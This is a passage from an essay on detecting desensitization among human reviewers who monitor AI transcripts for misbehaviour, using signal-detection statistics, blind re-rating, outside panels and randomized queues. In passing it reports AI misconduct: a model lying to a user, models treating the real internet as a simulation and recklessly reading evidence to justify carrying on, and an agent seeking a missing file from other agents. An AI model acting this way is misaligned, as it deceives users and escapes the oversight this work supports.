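A small queue makes the test slow. If a reviewer escalated 18 of 20 serious test cases in one year and 14 of 20 in another, the difference could easily be chance. To detect a fall from 90% to 70% reliably, the company needs about 60 serious test cases in each period. At five a week, a whole team would see that many in 12 weeks. If five people share the queue, each would need more than a year, and the reviewer's judgement may have changed again by then. The company may have to measure only the team as a whole, or have reviewers judge batches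 of old transcripts outside the normal queue, where they would know it was a test.

### Telling desensitization from discounting

The reviewer in the example could have become stricter because of discounting, after seeing hundreds of flags that turned out to be red-teaming. Or the reviewer could be desensitized, believing that the model lied to a user but no longer thinking that a lie is worth the time to investigate. In either case, the reviewer would close the same transcripts and get the same d′ and c, because those numbers describe decisions and not the reasons for them. A manager who asked for fewer escalations could produce the same result without changing what the reviewer believes.

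One remedy is to ask reviewers after each decision how likely it is that the model really did this outside a test, and how serious it would be, from 0 to 100, if it did. A reviewer who discounts alerts as probable tests might answer 20% and 80, while a desensitized one might answer 90% and 40. To remove the doubt, the company can also tell reviewers that a case is confirmed and ask only how serious it is.

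A low rating alone doesn't show a decline, since some reviewers are lenient from the start. The company would therefore ask reviewers to rate again cases they rated years earlier, mixed in with new ones and without the dates or old scores.

Reviewers who rate a case again should see exactly the same information as the first time, because new facts can change a rating even when the reviewer's judgement hasn't changed. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Within months, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The staff had learned more about the same transcripts, but anyone who compared only their two verdicts might have thought they had become more easily alarmed.

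Reviewers will also remember striking cases, and in the headline experiments, participants found a misdeed slightly less unethical if they had read about it before. Some of the old cases should therefore be ones that only a colleague has rated.

Blind re-rating still can't remove the effect of what reviewers have learned about AI since their first ratings. An agent's note asking other agents for a missing file has looked worse since July 2026 than it did in May. Other behaviour may now look milder for good reasons, such as better safeguards that make it harmless. Comparing experienced reviewers with new ones helps, because reviewers who rate the same transcripts in the same week have read the same news. If only the experienced reviewers rate confirmed cases as less serious, exposure to the work becomes a more likely cause.

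Newcomers may overreact, though, as the newest medical students seemed to when they rated other people's pain. A panel that has investigated each case at length could provide a better standard. Suppose newcomers give a confirmed deception 80 out of 100 on average and experienced reviewers give it 60. If the panel gives it 62, experience has probably made the reviewers' judgement more accurate, but if the panel gives it 80, the experienced reviewers are underrating it. The panel should include people from outside the company, since senior staff have seen the most misbehaviour and may be desensitized themselves.

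The comparison also has to account for reviewers who leave, because those who stay may have been calmer to begin with. The company can check this later if every new reviewer rates a standard set of transcripts in their first week. A better design would randomly assign new reviewers to a queue full of real misbehaviour or a more ordinary one, then compare their ratings of the same confirmed cases after six months. The reviewers could then swap queues. If the ratings recovered within a few weeks, the cause would be closer to the shifting standards in Levari's experiments than to a lasting loss of concern.

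Together, these tests could separate the explanations:

| Pattern | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| d′ falls in busy weeks and recovers in quiet ones | Overload |
| c rises for the kinds of flag that are usually false, and ratings of confirmed cases don't change | Discounting |
| c rises for every kind of flag, and reviewers rate confirmed cases lower than they used to and lower than the panel does | Desensitization |
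| Escalations fall, but reviewers' private ratings don't change | Missing rules or authority |

Several of these patterns could appear at once, and a small effect would go undetected. The repeated headlines lowered ratings by about 1.4 points out of 100. A company would need about 550 reviewers, each giving a similar set of ratings, to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. A team of ten could detect only a much larger fall, of perhaps 10 or 20 points, but a fall of that size is also far more likely to change which transcripts they escalate.
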